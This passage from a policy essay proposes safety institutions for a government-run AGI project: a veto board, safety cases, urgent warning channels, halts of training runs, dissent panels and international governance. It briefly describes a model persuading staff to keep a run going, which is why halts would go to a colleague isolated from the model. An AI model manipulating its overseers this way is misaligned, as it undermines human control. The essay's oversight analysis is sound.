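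The government could take control of AI gradually, without ever making a single decision to nationalize it. Officials could first require reports and install resident inspectors, then require their approval for large training runs, and finally choose companies' directors and executives. In March 2026, Altman said that a takeover did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", but thought close partnership with governments was very important, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The Defense Department had just threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

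The early steps of a gradual government takeover need not weaken outside oversight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every commercial reactor without owning any of them. But once officials choose the executives or set the release date, they share the blame for stopping a project and the credit for finishing it. A gradual takeover could reach that point without any vote on who should regulate afterwards.

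### A board that can say no

If the US government built AGI itself, it could still design the project to be careful. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) takes no position on whether such a project is wise but proposes seven safety features for it. The most important is a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would give the legal power to refuse permission for large training runs and for new uses of a model inside the project.

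Before each major stage, the technical teams would have to give the board a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe enough. If they could not make one, the work would stop. High-stakes decisions would need a supermajority, so on a five-member board that required four votes, two opposing members could block a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary.

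Such a board would separate the decision from the people who gain most from going ahead. The closest existing model, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, is weaker because the Department of Energy must respond to its recommendations but can reject them. Congress created the board in 1988 to oversee the nuclear weapons plants, and no more than three of its five members may come from one party. In 2018 the department restricted the board's access to information and facilities, and Congress changed the law the following year to protect that access.

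A president could still weaken a board by choosing compliant members or dismissing difficult ones. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies from within, and that June he removed an NRC commissioner. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a special inspector general for the AGI project, but a president could dismiss that official too.

Congress could also keep some decisions for itself. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* warns that legislators have only a limited ability to write rules for government AI in advance, because building and using it involves so many choices. A vote on each major deployment would avoid that problem. It would also involve people with different electoral incentives from the president's. A president with a 20 percent chance of reelection might want to risk a release to improve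 those odds, but opponents in Congress would have little reason to help.

### Getting bad news to the top

Several of the other features are meant to correct the leaders' estimate of the danger. One team would only estimate the risk, while other people managed it. Technical staff would have to report whenever a model reached certain abilities or the computing power behind it grew by a set amount. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes sending urgent warnings through a system like the one US intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A government can therefore deliver a warning quickly, but the president still has to believe it.

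Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by calling a designated colleague who had no contact with the model, so that the model could not persuade that colleague to let the run continue. The staff would then have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line. But stopping a line for a few minutes causes little disruption, and an engineer would need much more courage to halt a national project during a race.

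The project would therefore also need a safe way for staff to disagree. At the NRC, an employee with a safety concern can take it to a three-person panel, ideally of experts outside the employee's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting a representative present the case so that the employee could stay anonymous. Existing channels have a mixed record because fear of retaliation has often stopped people from using them.

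Publishing reports would let outsiders check the project's claims. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Kokotajlo proposed requiring every developer to tell the public what its internal systems can do, what goals and limits they are supposed to have, and why anyone should believe they have them. Even a bad answer would be useful, because the public would learn that the developer had no better one.

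Aviation shows why somebody independent has to read safety reports. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, found records of 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when planes and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic, already had the data, but it permanently closed the nearby stretch of helicopter route only in the week the board published its findings.

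Two government bodies were involved in that collision, and a third, the safety board, exposed what they had missed. A state can therefore investigate itself if it gives the job to a separate body. But the safety board does not normally investigate accidents that involve only military aircraft, and officials running a military AI project would probably ask for the same exemption.

### Giving more people a vote

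None of these features would make a government count harm to foreigners. A project run by several countries might, because each government would represent its own citizens. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population. Together with the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, it has about 13 percent. The precaution worth $3.4 trillion to Americans in the earlier example would be worth about $11 trillion to this larger group, but the other 87 percent or so of humanity would still be unrepresented.

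*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership of this kind between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would start with a pilot project and gradually absorb other projects. Belfield argues that it could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one country or by big technology companies. Separate institutions would inspect national regulators and restrict the supply of advanced chips to countries that refused to take part.

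Access to chips would be a strong reason to join, but an ally that relied on the United States for its chips might hesitate to vote against an American training run. Kokotajlo's most ambitious proposal would put all AGI research in a United Nations project, where a diverse group of countries would vote on each major training run and send their own experts to debate its safety. Including China would also end much of the race to build AGI.

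The best evidence that shared institutions make governments care about their neighbors comes from rivers. Sigman found extra pollution near borders mainly outside the European Union, whose members had decades to build common laws and courts. Cleaning a river also gives nobody a military advantage. The closest precedent for AI is the United States' failed 1946 proposal for an international authority to own the most dangerous nuclear work. The United States wanted to keep its own bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb in 1949.

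Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even an international collaboration would be enough, since involving more countries would not make superintelligence easier to control. It would help if one country could refuse to continue and make the others stop. Time may be the larger problem, because Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027.
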